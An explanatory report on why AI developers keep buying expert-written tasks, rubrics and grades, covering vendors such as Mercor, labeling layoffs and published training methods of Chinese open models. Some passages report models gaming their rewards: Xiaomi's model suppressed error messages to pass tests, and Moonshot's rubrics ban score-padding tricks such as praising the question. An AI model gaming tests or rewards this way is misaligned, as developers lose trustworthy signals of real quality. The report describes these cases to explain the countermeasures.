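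Developers who train with an AI judge also need independent tests of whether it is right, because asking the same model again reveals little. Mercor runs the customer's model ten times on a task and scores the attempts with the rubric. Software and human reviewers then check whether high scores go to what the task was meant to reward. Mercor can also compare an automated grader's scores with people's preferences. Experts could keep this work even if AI judges rarely made mistakes, much as companies with honest accountants still pay auditors.

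However, testing takes far less labor than training. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that demand for training environments was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. If that impression is typical, benchmarks make up only 5 to 9 percent of environment purchases, too little to explain the vendors' growth.

A better candidate is knowledge that nobody has written down. Foody said in 2025, in a remark collected by Buteau, that in many areas of law the right approach "exists more in the heads of experts". In November 2026 he added a second kind of missing knowledge, how a particular company does a task under its own systems, policies and standards. Much software work, by contrast, is recorded in public. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay by lvwerra, counts 28 million public code repositories with more than a billion recorded changes, so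 a model can learn from how programmers fixed their mistakes as well as from the finished code. No comparable public record shows how law firm partners correct juniors' drafts.

Missing knowledge could itself cause a gap in AI feedback, because an AI judge can't apply a convention it has never encountered, so the two ideas don't really compete. But if missing knowledge is the cause, the gap may close piece by piece. Once a lawyer has written the convention into a rubric, the judge can apply it millions of times and the developer doesn't need to pay for it again.

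Contract terms are another possible reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. A company with a weaker model may therefore have to hire people for feedback that a rival's model could have given. Foody thinks a weaker model can learn from a stronger one, for example from tasks written by Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open model. But contract terms can't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among Mercor's largest customers. They are free to use their own models as judges, and they would gain little from a rival's model that is no better.

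The explanation might fit Chinese developers better. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to Forbes, as cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That estimate covers many kinds of data and doesn't separate work an American model could have done from work that needed a person.

Finally, developers may buy expert data as cheap insurance. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). In 2025 it had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, and $1 billion is 2.5 percent of that later annual rate. A developer could pay that much to protect the rest of its investment without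 firm evidence that AI feedback was worse. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that there are many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites, which would fit a market in which buyers don't check very carefully.

Zhu and Kang take the opposite view of the costs in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Much depends on which compute is counted. Spending on data looks small next to Anthropic's compute bill, which includes the cost of serving customers, but it can look very large next to the cost of the training run that uses the data. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of compute, and reports that the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. At $2,000 each, the price Foody mentions for a legal task, those tasks would have cost a customer $3.6 million, about seven times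 the cost of the compute. The insurance explanation may hold for the richest developers, but it seems unlikely to explain why a smaller company would pay that much.

### What Foody, Patel and their critics conclude

Foody expects demand for expertise to compound as models improve, and Mercor's $20 billion valuation depends on investors believing him. He argues that only people can measure what lies beyond a model's abilities, so every improvement creates a need for harder tasks. In *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (2025), he wrote that reinforcement learning was becoming effective enough for models to master any evaluation, which would leave building evaluations as the main obstacle to using AI agents across the economy. He also claims that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply.

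Tasks do stop being useful as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models through Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. Dagens PS reports that he has then watched the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. A developer then needs new problems, as Foody would predict, but it also needs people who can still write them, so demand can compound only while some experts know more than the models do. Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* describes this difficulty at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were relying more heavily on experts.

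Foody makes exceptions for mathematics, which suits verifiable rewards, and for some coding tasks. In cyber defence, a developer needs fewer people to check results because it can set an attacking model against a defending one. Foody's claim that a grader must be more capable than the model it grades is also stronger than his business requires, because Mercor's rubrics let an AI judge mark answers it might not have been able to write.

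In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) draws a different lesson from the same spending: he thinks it shows that developers expect models to go on learning poorly on the job. Developers pay a supply chain of companies to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, as people do, this training is pointless. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that could do about 95 percent of knowledge work, is not close.

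Patel answers two objections. The first is that developers need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how models can learn from experience. He replies that such a researcher wouldn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides, so this can't be why developers teach that skill. The second is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but argues that most jobs depend on skills that are particular to one company and change from day to day.

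His argument is about how models learn, which is separate from how well AI judges grade. A model with a flawless AI judge might still need thousands of practice tasks before it could use Excel, and another model might learn quickly but have nobody competent to correct it. The dilemma also leaves out timing. Even if models will learn on the job in three years, a developer can profit from selling Excel skills until then.

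In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put the puzzle to Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which is a large buyer of this kind of data. Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every skill. He compared them with pretraining text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of books and did poorly on other writing, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to handle tasks it hadn't been trained on. He expects a broad enough range of RL tasks to produce similar generalization. He conceded that models need far more data than people do. He was least certain about work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel, though he said skills were already carrying over to it from verifiable tasks.

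Foody's talk offers a little evidence for Amodei. He reports that GLM 4.7, after training on Mercor's 1,800 tasks, also improved on two other sets of professional tests, including one without the simulated files used in that training. This weakens the case for Mercor's proposal to build environments for every occupation, because the better such skills transfer, the fewer environments a developer needs. But one vendor's result on a few related office tasks can't settle whether models will generalise to whole jobs.

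AI models could also take over writing the tasks, which would make AI and expert work substitutes at that stage too. In 2025, Redwood Research expected this to happen gradually, with models helping people build environments well before they could build good ones on their own. It guessed that models were about three years from doing the work mostly independently, because a new type of environment takes human engineers a few days. Erdil and colleagues expected a near-term shift in the opposite direction, from automatically generated tasks to tasks that full-time specialists spend months on. Foody describes a mixture, in which lawyers outline a case from their own practice, models help fill in the emails and documents, and lawyers then write the questions and rubrics with a model's help.

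### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and total spending can't show which ones are, because all of them are consistent with developers paying experts a lot. But they predict different things about the work developers buy, the results of training models on different kinds of feedback, and how often AI judges agree with experts. It is particularly useful to compare an AI judge's verdicts with and without an expert's rubric. If the rubric brings the judge's verdicts close to the experts', developers need experts mainly to set the standard, but if the verdicts remain far from the experts', developers also need experts to do the grading.

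| Explanation | Work that developers buy | Training experiments | Agreement studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges grade some tasks badly | Grading and comparison of answers, concentrated in those fields | Expert grades produce better models than AI grades | AI judges agree with experts less often than experts agree with each other, even with a rubric |
| Experts supply tasks and rubrics | Prompts, rubrics and reference answers, with little routine grading | AI grading with expert rubrics works as well as expert grading, and AI-written rubrics do worse | Agreement is high with an expert's rubric and lower without one |
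| Developers need independent tests | Small sets of test questions and checks on AI judges | AI feedback trains models as well as expert feedback | Agreement is high on average, with some errors that AI judges share |
| Experts have unwritten knowledge | Much work in law, medicine and company procedures, and little in mathematics or routine code | Expert data helps even when the AI judge is a stronger model | Agreement is lowest in fields with few public records |
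| Contract terms block AI feedback | Work that a rival's model could do, bought mainly by developers behind the leaders | Feedback from the best rival model works as well as expert feedback | Experts agree more with the best model than with the developer's own |
| Expert data is cheap insurance | Broad purchases with little selection by field | Expert data adds little | Agreement is high in most fields |
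| Models don't learn on the job | Practice tasks for particular programs and jobs | Practice at one job helps little with others | No clear prediction |

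## Evidence from the work itself: what experts are hired to do and which labeling jobs were cut

If AI judges grade professional work badly, we would expect developers to pay experts mostly to grade it, and if the judges grade it well, mostly to write tasks, reference answers and rubrics. Workers, reporters and vendors describe experts doing both, and their most detailed recent accounts are about writing these materials.

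### What bankers, copywriters and lawyers make

In October 2025 OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers writing prompts and building financial models for $150 an hour, as El Chmouri reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (2025). A financial model is a spreadsheet used to forecast a company's results and to estimate, for example, what a buyer could afford to pay for it. Junior bankers spend long hours building these spreadsheets, and OpenAI wants its systems to take over that work. The former bankers, who had worked at firms such as Goldman Sachs and KKR, came through outside vendors and each built one model a week, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks*.

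Copywriters earn less. Katya, a former journalist, had moved into content marketing and seen AI automate much of that too when she answered an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which quotes her story from The Verge and New York Magazine. Hundreds of people were already on the project. They wrote requests that somebody might send to a chatbot, the chatbot's ideal reply, and a detailed checklist of what made the reply ideal, according to Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which quotes the same article.

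Lawyers who work for Mercor turn cases from their own practice into tasks with rubrics. Foody gave no hourly rate for this work, but Data Annotation advertises $75 to $150 an hour for specialists, which is a rough guide. On some projects, lawyers, consultants and bankers act out the business of an invented company together, and their slides, meeting notes and forecasts become training material.

These jobs and others like them yield seven kinds of product.

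| Product | What the expert hands over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison or rating | A verdict on a model's output | A video editor rates clips |
| Prompt on which models fail | A question that current models often get wrong | Meta engineers write puzzles and try them on several companies' models |
| Reference answer | A finished piece of work | A banker's spreadsheet |
| Rubric | Criteria for a good answer | A copywriter's checklist |
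| Software test | Code that checks whether a program works | A test supplied with a coding problem |
| RL environment | A simulated workplace and its files | An invented company with emails and forecasts |
| Evaluation | A fixed set of tasks for measuring models | 200 cases from banking, law, consulting and medicine |

Only a comparison or rating requires the expert to judge a model's output. With the other products, a program or an AI judge can do the judging afterwards, as many times as the developer likes. (A developer can also train a model to imitate a reference answer directly, with no grading at all.)

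The 200 cases are Mercor's own test, APEX, and they show why developers want tasks that models fail. Sacra's *Mercor*, a company profile for investors, reports that the best model when APEX was released, GPT-5, scored 64.2 percent. Mercor followed it with APEX-Agents, a set of longer office tasks. At launch, leading agents completed fewer than 25 percent of these tasks on the first attempt and about 40 percent within eight attempts.

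The agents failed all eight attempts on about 60 percent of the tasks. If every task had offered the same 24 percent chance of success, they would have done so on only about 11 percent (0.76⁸). When every attempt at a task scores zero, reinforcement learning has no better attempt to favor, so the developer needs a worked solution for the model to imitate, an easier version of the task, or a rubric that gives credit for partial success.

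Partial credit can make a large difference to scores. Sacra reports that a model trained on Mercor's data passed 26.6 percent of the corporate law tasks on the first attempt but had a mean score of 54.8 percent. Mercor wrote these tests and sells data for improving the scores, so it has an interest in making them hard. Newer models will also have beaten the launch results. Even so, the arithmetic is why the most useful task is usually one that a model fails often but not always.

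### From an expert's draft to a training score

Workers rarely see what happens to a task after they submit it. The stages below combine accounts from Katya, Foody and a screenwriter named Fowler, but the bakery is invented.

1. **Prompt.** A copywriter writes: "Our bakery reopens on 3 May after the flood. Write an email to our customers in under 120 words."
2. **Reference answer.** She writes the email that she would have sent to the client.
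3. **Rubric.** She lists what makes the email good. It gives the date (weight 1.0), it stays under 120 words (0.7), and it is "warm and engaging" (0.3).
4. **Review.** Fowler typed her rubrics into an Airtable, a kind of shared online database, and waited in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk a task through with a reviewer, as she recounts in an article that Longreads excerpted. A reviewer of the bakery rubric might object to "warm and engaging", because two graders could easily disagree about it. The copywriter changes it to "thanks customers for their patience".
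5. **Trial.** Suppose that when Mercor runs the customer's model ten times on the task, one email promises every customer a free croissant. The owner offered no such thing, but the email meets all three criteria and scores 1.0. The copywriter adds a fourth criterion, "promises nothing that the owner did not mention", with a weight of 1.0. The same email now earns 2.0 of 3.0 points, or 0.67.
6. **Training.** The model writes a fresh batch of emails, an AI judge marks each one against the four criteria, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely.

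The copywriter finished well before the sixth step. Her opinion that a business email mustn't invent offers now affects every score, but only because somebody noticed the croissant. A fault that nobody notices during the trial would also affect every score.

Snorkel AI uses software for much of its checking. The company says, according to Reuters, that it has tens of thousands of specialists in fields such as coding, law and medicine working alongside thousands of specialized AI models and agents. Snorkel has not said how many of the checks need a person.

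A model is well suited to checking whether a reference answer meets its rubric, or whether two criteria reward the same thing, because neither check requires knowing more law than the lawyer who wrote the material. Checking whether the lawyer is right is harder. If the model disagrees with her, either could be wrong, and the disagreements that matter most will come in areas where the model is weak. A vendor could send those cases to a second expert, in which case AI checking would save a lot of labor on routine faults but much less on difficult ones.

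Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, claims that all useful data will need both human input and automated methods. That could remain true even if developers cut expert hours by nine-tenths. If one doctor writes a rubric and an AI judge uses it to grade a million answers, every grade has "some human input".

### How much of the work is still grading

Foody says Mercor now sells mostly tasks rather than experts' hours. Ratner's list of what experts do at Snorkel includes scenarios, tasks and rubrics, but no routine grading. The copywriters, the bankers and Fowler all spent their time producing tasks or standards, whereas InstructGPT's labelers in 2022 spent much of their time ranking outputs. This is reasonable evidence that the work has moved toward writing the standards that AI judges apply, at least in the part of the market that vendors promote and reporters cover.

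But developers and vendors still pay people to grade. Katie Williams, a video editor, had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months when she spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. Surge's chief executive says sales of older kinds of data are still rising, along with sales of newer kinds. Contrary Research expects AI agents to increase demand for experts who can assess long chains of reasoning and unusual cases, though this is a prediction about need, not a count of jobs. Writing projects also involve grading, because reviewers judge the experts' drafts and check the AI judge's marks.

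Mercor, Surge and Snorkel describe the change but don't give the share of hours or money that goes to each kind of work. The share of the work that is grading could fairly be measured by hours, pay, items produced or total judgments, including those made by AI, but nobody outside the companies can calculate any of these. The result can vary widely between measures. Suppose an expert works 30 hours a week, half on rubrics that take three hours each and half on comparisons that take fifteen minutes each. She produces 5 rubrics and 60 comparisons, so rubrics account for half of her hours and pay but only 8 percent of her items. If an AI judge then applies each rubric to 320 answers, as in the costed example earlier, her rubrics lead to 1,600 AI grades, far more than her own 60 comparisons.

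### Google's raters and xAI's tutors

Job cuts can also be evidence that AI is replacing workers. If AI judges have taken over the easier grading, the people who used to do it should be losing work.

In August 2025 the firms that supply Google with contract raters laid off more than 200 of them without warning, according to a WIRED investigation reported by Goreja (2025). Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic employed more of the affected workers than any other firm. The raters scored, rewrote and tested answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In 2023 Google had begun building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, including writers and teachers.

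Some raters feared that they had trained the systems that replaced them. Replacement seems most plausible in this case, because a developer would use raters' verdicts to train an AI judge. Confirming it would require evidence that a model went on to make the judgments those 200 people had been making. Google buys this work from several firms, so it could also have cut costs by moving the work to another supplier or buying fewer ratings, which would have looked the same to the people who lost their jobs.

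Reorganization better explains the job cuts at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On September 12, 2025, xAI emailed at least 500 members of its data annotation team, its largest team, to say it was reducing the number of general AI tutors, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. These tutors sorted and explained the raw data used to train the chatbot Grok. xAI was hiring specialist tutors at the same time.

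In March 2026 xAI was advertising for bankers, traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts who could teach Grok to reason about leveraged loans, distressed debt and mortgage-backed securities, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). The company also looked for accountants, scientists and comedians.

xAI therefore replaced some people with other people. This fits the theory that AI feedback can cover general judgments but not professional ones. It fits equally well with a belief that general labeling had stopped improving Grok, whoever did it.

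xAI had paused its specialist hiring by June 3, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The pause is evidence against reading the 2025 layoffs as proof that specialists are indispensable. But xAI kept the specialists it had. Less than a week later, it put a new manager from SpaceX's Starlink service in charge of a human data team that still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

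xAI differs from its rivals in employing many of these people itself, where the others rely on contractors from outside firms. It is also a customer of Scale AI, by Scale's account. When such a company cuts its own tutors, a vendor may pick up some of the work. A layoff at a developer therefore doesn't show that total spending on human labeling fell.

### Amazon's closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a website where businesses and researchers paid people a few cents at a time for small tasks that computers did badly. In 2018 it tried to reposition the site as a tool for labeling AI training data. Amazon announced that it would accept no new customers from July 30, 2026, and would add no features, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Amazon said in a banner on the site that the change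 would not affect existing users.

Mechanical Turk "permanently closed on September 30, 2026", according to Amazon's notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon gave customers until October 30 to approve or reject work they had already received. Customers also lost the option of using Mechanical Turk workers in SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's data-labeling service, and Augmented AI, its service for having people review a model's decisions.

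Amazon said only that it had decided to close Mechanical Turk "following an assessment", as quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The link with AI comes from commentators. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that AI systems have taken over some of the simple tasks the platform was built for. That must have reduced demand, but the rise of vendors who screen and manage their labelers could have done so too. Quality was also a problem, since many workers were using AI to do the tasks.

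The case has little bearing on experts, because a business can stop paying people to identify shop signs in photographs and still need a cardiologist to write a rubric. If anything, the closure shows how much the trade has changed since 2005, when a vendor could sell human judgment without checking who provided it.

### Meta's engineers and their keystrokes

Meta moved thousands of people into labeling. In March 2026 it created a unit called Applied AI to build tools and evaluations for coding agents, and at first asked for volunteers. A month later the unit's head, Maher Saba, told selected engineers that the transfers "aren't optional", according to The Standard's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team*. By June the unit had about 6,500 engineers and product managers (WIRED, 2026). Those who refused had to leave the company, and some who stayed called themselves draftees.

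Some of the unit's 6,500 employees had to produce two tasks a week, each a complex programming problem for training or testing models. Because only part of the unit had this quota, it required fewer than 13,000 tasks a week in total. Others wrote puzzles to test how reliably models from Meta and its competitors could solve them. Employees described the work as easy, mechanical and "soul-crushing". One said it didn't use their full skills, so Meta may not have needed such senior people for it.

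Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a memo that the unit's work was critical to improving Meta's models, and that it let talented people contribute while the company created other roles for them. The unit was therefore partly a place to put staff during a reorganization, and its size overstates how many expert labelers Meta would have hired for the work.

Meta was also cutting costs. In May it laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and cancelled 6,000 vacancies. According to Thubron's *Meta is reassigning 7,000 workers to AI jobs*, the company presented the cuts as a way to offset its other investments, in a year when its capital spending could reach $145 billion. The unit also started the same month Meta suspended its work with Mercor over the data breach, so a shortage of outside data could have been another motive, although Saba and Zuckerberg didn't mention a shortage.

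Replacing people with AI was a goal rather than the cause of the job cuts. Saba wanted agents eventually to do most of the building, testing and shipping of Meta's software, with people monitoring them. In August, Meta was reported to have dropped a restructuring that would have laid off thousands, because the AI wasn't good enough (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*).

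Meta also looked for ways to get training data from employees without asking them to write it. In April 2026 it began recording the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its American staff in certain work programs, with occasional screenshots for context. The memo introducing the scheme, the Model Capability Initiative, said employees could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

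More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the recording program. In early June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions (Allwork.Space, *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash*, 2026). On June 22 it paused the whole program because anyone in the company had been able to access sensitive data from the recordings (The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). A spokesperson said that Meta had no indication of improper access. The pause doesn't show whether the recordings were useful for training.

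Recordings would in any case have replaced only part of what experts supply. A recording can show that an accountant opened one spreadsheet and copied a figure into another, but not why she chose that figure, whether it was correct, or how to score a model that did something different. Someone still has to turn the recording into a task and define what counts as success.

Another Meta scheme comes closer to expert labeling. Saba asked engineers across the company to make at least one change to Meta's code each week with MetaCode, its in-house coding agent, and encouraged them to fix the agent's mistakes and submit the corrections, The Information reported. Each correction provides a reference answer, which is the fixed code, and a preference comparison in which the engineer's version wins. Saba, who runs the program and so has an interest in its success, said that the engineers' use and feedback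 had already improved the coding of the model Muse Spark 1.1, and that Meta would use the corrections to post-train its successor. By his account, highly paid engineers are correcting a model in coding, the field where automatic checks work best.

### Working conditions and the quality of the data

Vendors can start and stop projects at short notice. Between February and April 2026, Fowler was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms. The software she was using would disappear from her screen while she was writing rubrics. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

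Work can arrive just as suddenly. Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) describes a project on which new tasks were announced at seven in the evening. One worker asked how long they would last, and another wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, and the workers swapped tips on staying awake. A worker who writes a rubric at four in the morning to secure her share of the tasks probably makes more mistakes than she would after a night's sleep. And when a team breaks up after a few weeks, its members' agreements about borderline cases are lost.

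Most of Mercor's contractors can't be working full weeks. Sacra reports that more than 30,000 are active in a given week, that Mercor pays them over $2 million a day in total, and that their average pay is above $85 an hour. That works out to about $467 a week for each contractor, or five and a half hours of work at $85 an hour. The estimate is rough because all three figures are minimums and may come from different months. Still, it suggests that advertised hourly rates are a poor guide to what an expert can expect to earn.

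Pay rates can also fall. Mercor had roughly 5,000 people on a project called Musen. It moved workers to a new project at lower pay, citing the new project's "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours, according to AI Productivity. The best-qualified workers usually have the most alternatives, so a pay cut may drive them out first. A vendor that checks only whether enough people remain could miss their departure.

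Secrecy affects quality more directly. Katya was not told whose model she was training. A copywriter who doesn't know whether her rubric is for a marketing tool or a general chatbot has to guess how to weigh style against accuracy. Reviewers can give her some of the missing context if the vendor has shared it with them.

Many experts also believe they are training their own replacements. Williams joked about it with her friends, and Katya had already lost her previous career to AI. This belief gives experts a motive to hold back what they know, although freelancers who do so risk losing the work. None of these accounts measures how tiredness, turnover or resentment affects the finished data.

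The supply of experts depends partly on the same job losses. Sacra points out that banks and law firms are unlikely to share their working methods with a developer that could automate their business, so Mercor offers developers access to former employees of these firms. A banker who left last year still knows how her firm builds a valuation, but her knowledge may be out of date in five years, particularly if the firm has since handed the spreadsheet work to an AI agent. Developers would then need someone who still does the job.

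## Published training methods: where developers use people, AI judges and automatic checks

Developers' technical reports show more of what happens after experts submit their work. They explain how a model's answers were scored and sometimes mention who wrote the tasks. For 2025 and 2026, most of the detail comes from Chinese developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### From human comparisons to automatic checks, 2023 to early 2025

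Meta applied the InstructGPT method on a much larger scale to train Llama 2, released in July 2023. Human annotators made more than a million comparisons between answers and marked how much better the preferred answer was. Meta used these comparisons to train reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Sixteen months later, Tülu 3 built its preference data from GPT-4o's ratings of several models' answers to the same prompt. It used verifiable rewards for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check.

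DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) got most of its reasoning ability from rewards based on automatic checks in mathematics and code. Human annotators tidied some of the worked examples that R1 imitated before reinforcement learning began, and reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, which those checks could not measure.

### How Kimi K2 judges its own answers

Moonshot AI trained its open model Kimi K2 (July 2025) to grade its own replies to questions that automatic checks can't score, such as how to tell the acidosis patient's family that he may die. Kimi, the Moonshot team that built the model, presents the method as a way to get rubric-based feedback at scale on tasks that can't be verified. It works roughly like this:

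1. Moonshot fine-tunes the model on preference comparisons, some public and some its own, so that it starts out as a competent judge.
2. The model writes several replies to the question about the family.
3. The same model, now acting as the judge, compares the replies in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. Reinforcement learning makes replies like the higher-ranked ones more likely.
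5. The model also attempts problems with verifiable rewards, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the judge.

The last step is meant to keep the judge accurate, because a model that rewards itself could drift toward whatever it already tends to write. On a mathematics problem, a program can check which of two solutions is right, so training can correct a judge that prefers the wrong one. The judge also improves along with the model whose answers it grades.

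This correction helps with the reply to the family only if better judgment about algebra carries over to judgment about bad news. Some skills plausibly carry over, such as noticing that a reply contradicts itself. But the judge can't learn from algebra problems what hospital staff have learned about talking to relatives.

Moonshot's rubrics have a related weakness. Some ask for a clear, engaged and objective reply. Others forbid tricks that might earn easy points, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the reply is good. The rubrics also penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot concedes that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient will survive should tell the family so, but a judge that applied the rubrics perfectly could still steer the model away from saying this.

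People also contribute to K2's training before the AI judge marks any answers. Experts annotated some of the questions and answers in mathematics and science. Moonshot's data team wrote complicated prompts and rubrics for training the model to follow instructions, and some of the rubrics K2 uses to judge its own answers. For safety training, people wrote the first harmful requests, an attacking model disguised them as fiction or academic discussion, and an AI judge marked K2's replies.

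### DeepSeek-V4 and the end of the separate reward model

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, go further in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) divides tasks by how easily a program can verify them. Rules and software tests score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek stopped using a conventional reward model trained on human comparisons. Instead, V4 uses a rubric to reason about an answer and then scores it. Reinforcement learning trains V4 both to answer and to judge.

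DeepSeek claims that this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't say how many that is or who wrote the rubrics. The claim is strong evidence that DeepSeek no longer needs human comparisons on the scale of Llama 2's, but much weaker evidence that it can do without expert-written standards.

The company used these scores to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then merged more than ten of them into one model. In this last stage, the final model writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities a specialist would give each successive token. People don't grade these answers, but whatever the specialists learned from human annotations passes into the final model.

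DeepSeek (2026) states in its release documentation that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for post-training "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may be based on user input. It mentions third-party data providers only for pretraining. Of the developers discussed here, DeepSeek gives the clearest account of a strong model made with little outside labeling, though "research team" could include people hired to write questions.

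### GLM-5 and the purchase of mathematics problems

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used outside vendors for GLM-5 even in subjects where automatic checks work well. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the mathematics and science problems came from public datasets and from collections developed with annotation vendors. The team also worked with vendors on science and engineering questions designed to require external tools.

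The developers then kept only the problems that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. During training, judge models or other evaluation systems marked each answer as either right or wrong.

Zhipu needed new mathematics problems at the edge of what its model could do, and was willing to buy them even though it didn't need a person to mark the answers. Mathematics is probably the best-documented field, so this counts against the idea that developers pay experts mainly for knowledge that nobody has written down. Foody's exception for mathematics, which he considers well suited to automatic checks, therefore seems to apply more to marking answers than to supplying problems.

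To train GLM-5's tone, Zhipu scored general conversation with a mixture of fixed rules, reward models and AI judges, because each fails in a different way. Rules cover only what a programmer can specify, reward models are easy to exploit, and AI judges are harder to exploit but score less consistently than reward models. The team also added answers written by human experts as examples of style and quality, because it had found that optimizing on model-generated text alone produced writing that was recognizably a model's, often verbose and formulaic.

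An AI judge may be partly responsible for that problem, because it is unlikely to penalize habits it shares with the model. Developers can forbid these habits one at a time once somebody notices them, as with K2's rule against praising the question. Expert answers show the model good writing without anyone having to list every fault first.

### How MiMo-V2.6 combines tests with an AI judge

Xiaomi reports its training costs in unusual detail in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Reinforcement learning for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, cost $2.6 million in compute. Coding made up 68 percent of the tasks, visual design 13 percent, general tool use 12 percent, cybersecurity 4 percent and following a given context 3 percent.

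The coding tasks came partly from public repositories and partly from requests that Xiaomi employees contributed. The company also used public datasets and data from "licensed data vendors", which it doesn't name. AI agents turned much of this material into tasks and tests.

Software tests can be wrong, so Xiaomi checked them by having a coding agent try each task four times. A second agent then worked out what a correct solution required, judged each attempt, and compared its verdicts with the test results. A test was probably too lenient if it passed a solution the second agent judged wrong, and probably too strict if it failed one the agent judged right. Either kind of disagreement marked the task for further review.

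Passing the test still doesn't make a program well written. On some tasks that the model usually passed, an AI agent studied earlier attempts and wrote one rubric for the solution and another for the way the model had worked. An AI judge applied both, and Xiaomi multiplied the results:

reward = test result (0 or 1) × solution score × behavior score

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A tidy program that passes and has scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. A clumsy one that passes and has scores of 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. A program that fails gets 0, even if it is elegant.

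For the other coding tasks, the AI judge ranked attempts against each other. If two of four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5, so each passing attempt starts 0.5 above average and each failing one 0.5 below. These differences, known as advantages, determine how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt. If the judge gives the better passing attempt a quality factor of 1 and the other 0.5, their advantages become about 0.67 and 0.33. The total is still 1, but more of the encouragement goes to the better program. (Xiaomi also caps the adjustment and re-centers the results.)

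Xiaomi compared coding runs of its smaller model with and without this ranking. Without it, attempts grew rapidly longer and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. The model also adopted workarounds such as suppressing error messages, which can help a program pass a test but make it harder to maintain. Xiaomi found automatic checks insufficient on their own, even in coding. It added more AI feedback to correct them and doesn't describe having programmers grade the attempts.

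Grading took 12.7 percent of the compute cost for the larger model, or about $330,000. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts. If the whole run was the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts, grading cost about 44 cents per attempt. A simple AI judge costs only a few cents per attempt, but the judges used here also inspect files and run tests. At the $111 an hour that Mercor says it pays, 44 cents would cover 14 seconds of an expert's time.

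### Xiaomi's AI-written rubrics for office work

Xiaomi also used AI for work that Mercor would sell experts to do. To train MiMo-V2.6 on professional tasks, it collected real-world files and had AI agents build simulated offices around them, with documents, databases and imitation software. Other agents checked that names, dates and figures matched across the files. An agent then explored each office and wrote tasks based on the team's survey of common professional tasks, each with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. Software checked items such as database values, and an AI judge marked the more open-ended criteria.

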